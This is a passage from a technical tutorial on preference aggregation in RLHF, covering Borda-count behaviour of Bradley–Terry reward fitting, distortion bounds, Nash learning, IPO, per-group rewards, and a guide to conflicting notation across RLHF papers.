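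### Fitting one reward is a form of voting

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to comparisons from annotators with different preferences ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that each response beats the others. In voting, the Borda count gives candidates points based on their position on each ballot.

The proof uses the condition from the earlier section on fitting that, at the best fit, each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins. A response with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so when people compare all pairs equally often, its actual average win rate must also be higher.

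This rule can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of people rank the explanations A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Wins against the other two | Average win rate | Fitted reward relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% | −1.24 |

A is the Condorcet winner, but the fit puts B first because B does so well against C. Without C in the data, A would be ahead by 0.41. Whether B should come first is debatable, since 40% of people rank A last and nobody ranks B last.

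The result also depends on which responses people compare. If both responses in each pair are independent draws from μ, the Borda count becomes an average weighted by μ, and A comes first only when C makes up less than 20% of the draws. If the responses come from the tides example's reference policy, the three-way tie in the original cycle disappears and A gets the highest reward, because it beats B, the most common response. But when Bradley–Terry holds exactly, μ affects only how precise the estimates are.

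Voters can also manipulate a Borda count. In the table, the 60% could falsely claim to prefer C to B. B's average win rate would then fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, so A would win with 60%. Annotators who care about the resulting model therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

### How much average utility this can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the worst case. They assume that each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses according to Bradley–Terry with precision α (which they call β). A method's distortion is the largest possible value of

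(best achievable average utility) / (average utility of the method's policy)

given unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that the policy could deliver only half of what was achievable. If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(α) = (α/2) (1 + e^(−α)) / (1 − e^(−α))

For example, suppose α = 5, and 20% of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The first group chooses A 99.3% of the time and the second chooses it 37.8% of the time, so A wins 50.1% of its comparisons. A therefore looks no better than the other responses, even though its average utility is 0.2 and theirs is 0.08. This happens because the logistic curve flattens out, so a preference ten times as strong doesn't shift the choice probability ten times as far.

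RLHF has a weaker guarantee. Gölz and colleagues show that, without a KL limit, its distortion is at most D(α)², but for large α it can be at least about α, which is twice the general minimum.

| Precision α | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees get worse as users choose more precisely, because their choices then reveal less about how strong their preferences are. If users never make mistakes, the distortion of the Borda count is unbounded.

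Adding a KL limit can make RLHF's distortion grow exponentially with α. In Gölz and colleagues' construction, nearly all comparisons involve response C, but the reference policy almost never writes C. The fitted rewards for A and B therefore depend mainly on how often each beats C. A tiny minority that loves B can raise B's reward above A's, even though A has much higher average utility. The KL limit keeps the policy from writing C often, so maximizing the fitted reward favors B over A. The construction requires a large difference between μ and π_ref, and Gölz and colleagues leave open whether exponential distortion can occur when the two are equal. These results are worst cases over all possible populations, so they don't estimate the loss in any actual chatbot.

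### Replacing the reward with a preference function

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) learn a general preference function P(y_1 ≻ y_2 | x) instead of a reward function. The model takes both responses as input and predicts the share of people who would choose the first. The only requirement is that P(y_1 ≻ y_2 | x) and P(y_2 ≻ y_1 | x) add up to 1, so the function can represent cyclic preferences exactly.

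Without scores there is no highest score to look for, so Munos and colleagues define the goal as a game. Two players each choose a policy, and each wants people to prefer its responses to the other's. For a single prompt, the probability that policy π beats π′ is

P(π ≻ π′) = E_{y∼π, y′∼π′} [ P(y ≻ y′) ]

and the solution is

π* = argmax_π min_{π′} P(π ≻ π′)

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own policy. The game is symmetric, so the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent.

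For the cycle, let a, b and c be the probabilities that the policy writes A, B and C. Its win rates are:

- Against a policy that always writes A: ½ + (c − b)/6
- Against one that always writes B: ½ + (a − c)/6
- Against one that always writes C: ½ + (b − a)/6

For the policy's win rates against A, B and C all to be at least ½, c must be at least b, a at least c, and b at least a, so each probability must be ⅓. A policy that always wrote A would lose to C two-thirds of the time.

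Now suppose the groups make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population. A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The equilibrium gives A, B and C probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%. A fitted reward ranks them A, B, C, so a policy trained by RLHF with a very small β would almost always write A, although 60% of people prefer C to A. If the groups made up 34%, 33% and 33%, moving 1% of the population from the first group to the second would change the policy from almost always writing A to almost always writing B. Munos and colleagues point out that the equilibrium changes smoothly instead. In this case, each response's equilibrium probability would change by at most two percentage points.

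In the symmetric cycle, mixing responses doesn't make people happier on average. If the policy always writes A, a third of people get their first choice, a third their second and a third their last, and the same is true of the equal mixture. But under the mixture, nobody gets their last choice every time.

Social choice theorists had proposed the same solution decades earlier under other names, including the minimax winner and maximal lotteries. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that if a strict Condorcet winner exists, the solution always picks that response, without mixing. In the table above it would pick A, not B. But it would also pick A in the case of the weak majority and strong minority. Nash learning handles cycles, but it doesn't account for the intensity of preferences because it counts only how many people prefer each response.

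It does give the best possible guarantee against that problem. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds D(α), with or without a KL limit and however the comparisons are sampled. The equilibrium policy must win at least half the time against the policy with the highest average utility, which limits how far its own average utility can fall below that maximum.

In practice, Munos and colleagues keep the KL penalty, which each player pays for its own departures from π_ref. The equilibrium then satisfies

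π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( P(y ≻ π*) / β )

The policy appears on both sides of the equation, so there is no direct formula like the one for RLHF. With the equal-group cycle, the tides reference policy and β = 0.1, the solution is 30% A, 46% B and 24% C. As β falls, the shares approach a third each. To find this policy, Munos and colleagues draw one response from the current policy and another from a blend of the current and initial policies. The reward is the predicted probability that people prefer the first response to the second.

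*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single policy can play against itself. The policy generates several responses, a person or model compares them, and each response's reward is the share of the other responses it beats. The average of the policies during training approaches the minimax winner. In simulated control tasks with cyclic preferences, this method consistently found the mixed solution, while training on a reward model always produced a policy that made only one choice.

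Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, object that Nash learning still optimises an average. A policy that usually wins but occasionally produces something terrible can have the same win rate as one that is never terrible. They replace the average with measures that give more weight to bad outcomes. In their experiments, this improved safety win rates with no statistically significant loss in overall preference. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) is more conservative. It keeps a score for general quality and adds a separate cyclic term for matters such as style.

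### Optimising win rates directly

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, put several methods into one objective, called ΨPO:

E_{x∼ρ, y∼π, y′∼μ} [ Ψ( P(y ≻ y′ | x) ) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The policy competes against fixed responses from μ, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If Ψ(q) = log[q/(1 − q)] and Bradley–Terry holds, then Ψ turns each preference probability back into a reward difference:

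E_{y′∼μ} [ Ψ( P(y ≻ y′ | x) ) ] = r(x, y) − E_{y′∼μ} [ r(x, y′) ]

The last term is the same for every y, so this case has the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO.

The log odds have no upper limit. Raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the objective, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.4. If A always beats B, the reward gap is infinite and the optimal policy never writes B, however large β is. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues therefore set Ψ(q) = q, which gives identity preference optimisation (IPO). The optimal policy is

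π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp( P(y ≻ μ | x) / β )

where P(y ≻ μ | x) is the average probability of beating a response from μ. If A always beats B and both μ and π_ref write each half the time, these averages are 75% and 25%. The policy writes A 62% of the time with β = 1 and 99.3% of the time with β = 0.1, so the penalty keeps its effect.

IPO needs no reward model. For each recorded comparison, its loss is

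( log [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − log [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] − 1/(2β) )²

DPO keeps pushing the two log ratios apart, while this loss pulls their difference towards the fixed target 1/(2β).

IPO doesn't assume Bradley–Terry, but it has the same voting problem. P(y ≻ μ | x) is the Borda count weighted by μ, so IPO still scores B above A in the table when people compare all the responses equally often. Online IPO draws both responses from the current policy, so the opponent is that policy instead of μ. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that the optimum of online IPO is the Nash equilibrium of the KL-penalised game. This is because replacing μ with π* in the formula above gives the equilibrium condition.

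### Rewards for groups and individuals

In the original cycle, each of the three groups has a consistent ranking, so a separate reward function could fit each group's preferences even though no single one fits them all. If the system knows which group each user belongs to, it can give everyone their first choice. If it doesn't, the developer has to combine the three reward functions, but can at least choose the rule openly instead of getting a Borda count by default.

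Win rates alone can't identify the groups, because the same two-to-one cycle would appear if every individual chose A over B, B over C and C over A with probability two-thirds. Developers need to know who belongs to which group, or collect several comparisons from each person. The compared responses also have to differ in ways that people disagree about. Zhang and colleagues found that even in PRISM the responses were too similar to meet this condition.

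Fitting a separate reward function to each group doesn't determine how to weigh one group against another, because comparisons don't put the groups' rewards on a common scale. If the 40% chose without error, their comparisons would show that they prefer B but not that they prefer it by 5.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' method needs no group labels. It predicts a distribution of utilities for each response, which is wide where hidden context seems to matter. They tested it on the HH-RLHF dataset, where some labels reflect helpfulness and others harmlessness. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful response above a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into causing harm.

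| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One score, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, both, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, both, using a pessimistic score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The pessimistic score is the first percentile of the predicted distribution. Predicting a distribution didn't help on its own, and the improvement came from penalising responses on which the two kinds of label conflicted. This penalty is sensible when one side of the disagreement is about harm, but it would favour bland responses when the disagreement is about taste.

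Developers who know they have two objectives can keep them separate from the start. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) extends IPO to maximise the win rate on one kind of preference while limiting it on another, such as judgements of which response is more harmful.

### The case for keeping one reward

A single score is simple to use. Choosing the best of 500 responses takes 500 evaluations with a reward model, but comparing every pair with a preference function takes 124,750. Developers can also store a score, add it to the result of an automatic check or use it to filter data, and they can use the same reward model for best-of-n sampling and RLHF. A preference function needs something to compare each response with, and the result depends on what the developer chooses.

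Many violations of the assumptions also do little harm. A cycle among three poor responses doesn't matter if a fourth beats them all and the reward model ranks it first. Similarly, Gharat and colleagues found cycles alongside a clear winner in every dataset, though among models rather than responses. The 4.2% cyclic share in Chatbot Arena suggests that a single score captures most of the variation there. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) found that voting methods applied to early Chatbot Arena data mostly agreed with its Elo ratings, despite some cycles.

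Dong and colleagues describe a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues showing that if a single evaluator labels each comparison, RLHF respects pairwise majorities and selects a Condorcet winner where there is one. Part of the reason is that the "majority" on each pair is then one recorded label. If those labels form a consistent order, a reward function can reproduce all of them. The single-evaluator assumption describes most RLHF datasets well, but one person's label may differ from what most people would choose, so the result doesn't guarantee that the policy follows the majority preferences of the wider population.

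Dong and colleagues also report that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) restore two properties by reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss. The reward then follows majority preferences whenever they are consistent, and it never ranks a response above one that everyone prefers to it. In the earlier table, A returns to first place once the weight on comparisons with C falls below a certain point, so a developer can keep the scalar reward and change only the weights. Majority rule would still choose A over B, even though the 60% who prefer A barely care and the 40% who prefer B care a great deal.

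## How the notation differs between papers

Papers on RLHF use mostly the same mathematics but different symbols. A reader who assumes that a symbol means the same thing in two papers can mistake the policy for the reward model or read a penalty backwards. The table below compares the notation in six sources: Christiano and colleagues from 2017, Ziegler and colleagues from 2019, the InstructGPT paper from 2022, the DPO paper from 2023, the theoretical comparison of RLHF and DPO by Nika and colleagues from 2024, and Lambert's textbook. The first column gives the symbols used in the earlier sections. "None" means that the method has no such object, and "no symbol" means that the object exists but has no letter of its own.

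| Object | Christiano and colleagues | Ziegler and colleagues | InstructGPT | DPO | Nika and colleagues | Lambert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt x | None | x | x | x | x | x |
| Response y | Segment σ | y | y | y | y | y |
| Winner y_w and loser y_l | σ¹ and σ², with a label μ | y_b and the three other options | y_w, y_l | y_w, y_l | y^w, y^l | y_c, y_r |
| Trained policy π_θ | π | π | π_φ^RL | π_θ | π_θ | π_θ |
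| Reference policy π_ref | None | ρ | π^SFT | π_ref | μ | π_ref |
| Sampling policy μ | π as it trains | ρ, later also π | No symbol | π^SFT | No symbol | No symbol |
| Reward model r_φ | r̂ | r | r_θ | r_φ | r_ω | r_θ |
| KL coefficient β | None | β | β | β | β | β |
| Comparisons D | D | S | D | D | D_n | D |
| Prompt distribution ρ | None | D | Part of D_π, with π = π_φ^RL | D | ρ or D_n | D |

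The superscripts in σ¹ and σ² only number the two clips, and the label μ records which one the human preferred. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, and Lambert's c and r stand for "chosen" and "rejected".

### Letters that change meaning

In the InstructGPT paper, θ denotes the reward model's parameters and φ the policy's. The DPO paper uses φ for the reward model and θ for the policy. Lambert uses θ for both, writing r_θ and π_θ, although the two networks normally have separate parameters. He also writes the reward as r_θ(y|x), which looks like a conditional probability, but rewards can be negative and don't have to sum to 1.

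A subscript can also show where a policy came from. In *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025), π*_φ is the best policy for the fitted reward r_φ, so φ still denotes the reward model's parameters. Nika and colleagues instead use φ for a function that turns a prompt and response into a list of features, as do Liu, Shi and Sun.

Several other letters have even more meanings:

| Letter | Meanings |
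|---|---|
| σ | A trajectory segment (Christiano and colleagues); the logistic function (most later papers); the order of responses in a ranking (Lambert, who also uses it for the logistic function) |
| τ | A trajectory (Christiano and colleagues, Lambert); the KL coefficient (Munos and colleagues, Calandriello and colleagues, Liu, Shi and Sun); the order of responses in a ranking (the DPO paper); the transition rule (Skalse and colleagues) |
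| ρ | The original language model (Ziegler and colleagues); the prompt distribution (Nika and colleagues, Liu, Shi and Sun); the ratio of new to old token probabilities in PPO (Lambert) |
| μ | A label (Christiano and colleagues); the reference policy (Nika and colleagues, Munos and colleagues); the sampling policy (Calandriello and colleagues) |
| γ | The discount factor; the weight on the pretraining term (the InstructGPT paper) |
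| β | The KL coefficient; the precision of people's choices (Gölz and colleagues) |

Readers can often tell which meaning of γ applies from its value. Ziegler and colleagues report γ = 1, which means no discounting. The InstructGPT paper reports γ = 27.8, which can't be a discount factor because it is greater than 1. In the same paper, γ is 0 for the models trained without pretraining text. A reader who mistook that for a discount factor would conclude that these models ignored all future rewards, but OpenAI didn't discount rewards.

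The two uses of β are harder to tell apart because both are positive numbers that scale a reward. Raising β weakens the reward's effect if β is the KL coefficient and strengthens it if β is precision. Suppose A's reward is 1 higher than B's. If β is the KL coefficient, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B by e^(1/β). If β is precision, people choose A over B with odds of e^β to 1.

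| β | Factor on the policy's odds, if β is the KL coefficient | A person's odds, if β is precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 7.4 |

Some researchers, including Calandriello and colleagues, call the KL coefficient a "temperature". This differs from the sampling temperature T, which controls how random a language model's output is. Ziegler and colleagues used T = 0.7 for their style tasks.

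In most papers, r* is the true reward but π* is the best policy, and which policy is best depends on the objective. Nika and colleagues write π* for the best policy with the KL penalty and π^opt for the best one without it. They also use a plain V for expected reward and a script V for expected reward minus the penalty.

In *Q&A 2*, Lambert corrects three notation inconsistencies in his chapter on policy gradients. The chapter first wrote the reward for action a_t as R_{t+1}, a common textbook convention, and later switched to r_t. It also put the advantage after the gradient term, as in ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t|s_t) A(s_t, a_t), which could be read as taking the gradient of the advantage too. The advantage is only a weight, so he moved it to the front. The chapter also wrote averages over trajectories as E_{τ∼π}, a common shorthand that is slightly imprecise because a policy gives probabilities only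 for actions. In a conversation, this shorthand leaves out the user's part in producing the text.

### One D for prompts and comparisons

The DPO paper defines D as a set of triples (x, y_w, y_l), then writes the policy objective as an average over x ∼ D. Taken literally, this means the policy trains on the prompts from the comparisons. Nika and colleagues do the same with D_n, although they measure the final policy's performance over a separate prompt distribution ρ.

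The prompts used to train the policy can differ considerably from those in the preference data, because training a policy with a reward model requires prompts but no new labels. InstructGPT used 33,000 training prompts with ranked responses for the reward model and another set of 31,000 unlabeled prompts for reinforcement learning. If the second set contains many legal questions and the first contains none, the reward model has to score answers of a kind that nobody compared. Using D for both sets hides this mismatch. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* distinguishes them by using ρ for prompts and D for comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues also use two letters, but D stands for the prompts and S for the comparisons.

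The DPO paper uses D in a third way in a remark about normalisation. It says that earlier work normalises rewards so that the average of r_φ(x, y) over x, y ∼ D is zero "for all x". Averaging over the responses to each prompt separately would remove the arbitrary constant f(x) from every prompt, whereas averaging over the whole dataset would remove only one constant shared by all prompts. The formula suggests a whole-dataset average because it averages over x, but the words "for all x" suggest a separate average for each prompt.

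### Two equations rewritten

The InstructGPT paper gives the training objective as

objective(φ) = E_{(x,y)∼D_π} [ r_θ(x, y) − β log( π_φ^RL(y|x) / π^SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ E_{x∼D_pretrain} [ log π_φ^RL(x) ]

where D_π is short for the paper's D with the subscript π_φ^RL. It can be translated in four steps:

1. Swap the parameters and rename the policies. r_θ becomes r_φ, π_φ^RL becomes π_θ, and π^SFT becomes π_ref. The swap has to happen all at once, because changing every θ to φ first would leave both networks with the same letter.
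2. Replace (x, y) ∼ D_π with x ∼ ρ and y ∼ π_θ(·|x). D_π looks like a stored dataset, but the current policy writes these responses during training.
3. Replace the average log ratio with the KL divergence, which is what it equals when the responses come from π_θ.
4. In the last term, change γ to c and x to z. Here x is a piece of pretraining text, not a prompt.

The result is

J(θ) = E_{x∼ρ, y∼π_θ(·|x)} [ r_φ(x, y) ] − β E_{x∼ρ} [ KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ] + c E_{z∼pretraining data} [ log π_θ(z) ]

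The first two terms are the usual policy objective.

The second equation is the reward loss that Ziegler and colleagues used for choices among four responses:

loss(r) = E_{(x, y_0, …, y_3, b)∼S} [ log( e^(r(x, y_b)) / Σ_i e^(r(x, y_i)) ) ]

1. Change S to D and r to r_φ.
2. Change y_b to y_w, since b is the number of the option that the labeller picked.
3. Add a minus sign. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the labeller's choice, so its logarithm is largest when the model predicts well, while a loss should be smallest then.

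L(φ) = −E_D [ log( e^(r_φ(x, y_w)) / Σ_{i=0}^{3} e^(r_φ(x, y_i)) ) ]

With only two options, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

A version of the tides example with three options shows why the sign matters. Suppose a labeller picks A. A reward model that scores A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0 gives this choice a probability of 66.5%, and the printed formula gives −0.41. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 9.0% and the formula gives −2.41. Minimising the printed formula would therefore favour the model that scores the labeller's choice lowest. The missing sign is almost certainly a misprint, since the trained policies produced text that labellers preferred.

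Mandal and colleagues make a similar mistake. They correctly state the Bradley–Terry model as σ(r*(x, y⁺) − r*(x, y⁻)), but their next line expands it as 1/(1 + exp(r*(x, y⁺) − r*(x, y⁻))), which omits the minus sign in front of the reward difference. If the reward for y⁺ is higher by 1, the probability that people prefer y⁺ is 73.1% under the first formula and 26.9% under the second.

A missing minus sign isn't always a mistake. Liu, Shi and Sun write the reward fit as a quantity to maximise, so they don't need one. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) even has a plus sign in front of its penalty:

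J(π) = E_{x∼ρ, a∼π} [ r*(x, a) + η log( π_0(a|x) / π(a|x) ) ]

The plus sign is correct because the reference policy π_0 is in the numerator. Inverting the fraction changes the sign and gives the usual −η KL(π ‖ π_0). In this paper, a is the response and y is the label that records which of two responses was preferred.

### Words with more than one meaning

The term **preference model** has at least three meanings. Nika and colleagues use it for the Bradley–Terry model. Munos and colleagues use it for their preference function, which compares two responses and is not derived from a reward. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) calls this the general preference model and treats Bradley–Terry as the special case with a latent reward. Lambert also uses "preference model" to mean the reward model, which scores one response at a time. When the term refers to a trained network,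 the number of responses the network takes as input usually shows which meaning is intended.

**Reward model** normally means the fitted network r_φ. But the DPO paper calls r* a latent reward model, and *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* calls it the ground-truth reward model. The objective J(π) above contains r*, not the estimate a developer would train on.

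**Reference policy** usually means the policy in the KL penalty. Mandal and colleagues use the term for both that policy, π_ref, and the policy that generated the compared responses, π_src. They note that the two can differ.

**On-policy** has the strict and loose senses described earlier. According to the RLHF Book's *Definitions*, the loose sense can include responses from the instruction-tuned version of a model before any preference training. Comparisons between the supervised model's responses are therefore on-policy in the loose sense throughout training, but in the strict sense only until the first update.

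**Offline** can mean that the preference labels are fixed before training, or that the responses are. In Ziegler and colleagues' offline runs, only the labels were fixed, and PPO still generated new responses. Nika and colleagues also call their setting offline because the comparisons are fixed, although the RLHF objective they study averages over responses from the policy being trained. In discussions of DPO, offline usually means that the policy generates nothing during training. A paper can therefore compare "offline RLHF" with "offline DPO" when only the first method samples from the policy.

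### A checklist for reading a new paper

1. Which parameters belong to the policy and which to the reward model?
2. Is r the latent reward or a fitted estimate?
3. Which policy wrote the compared responses, and is it the same as the one in the KL penalty?
4. Do the prompts in the policy objective come from the comparison dataset or from somewhere else?
5. Is each formula meant to be maximised or minimised? Raise the winner's reward and check that the result moves the right way.
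6. Does a larger β, τ or η keep the policy closer to the reference, or make people's choices more reliable?
7. During training, does anyone collect new labels, and does the policy generate new responses?
8. Is one action a token, a whole response or a turn in a conversation?
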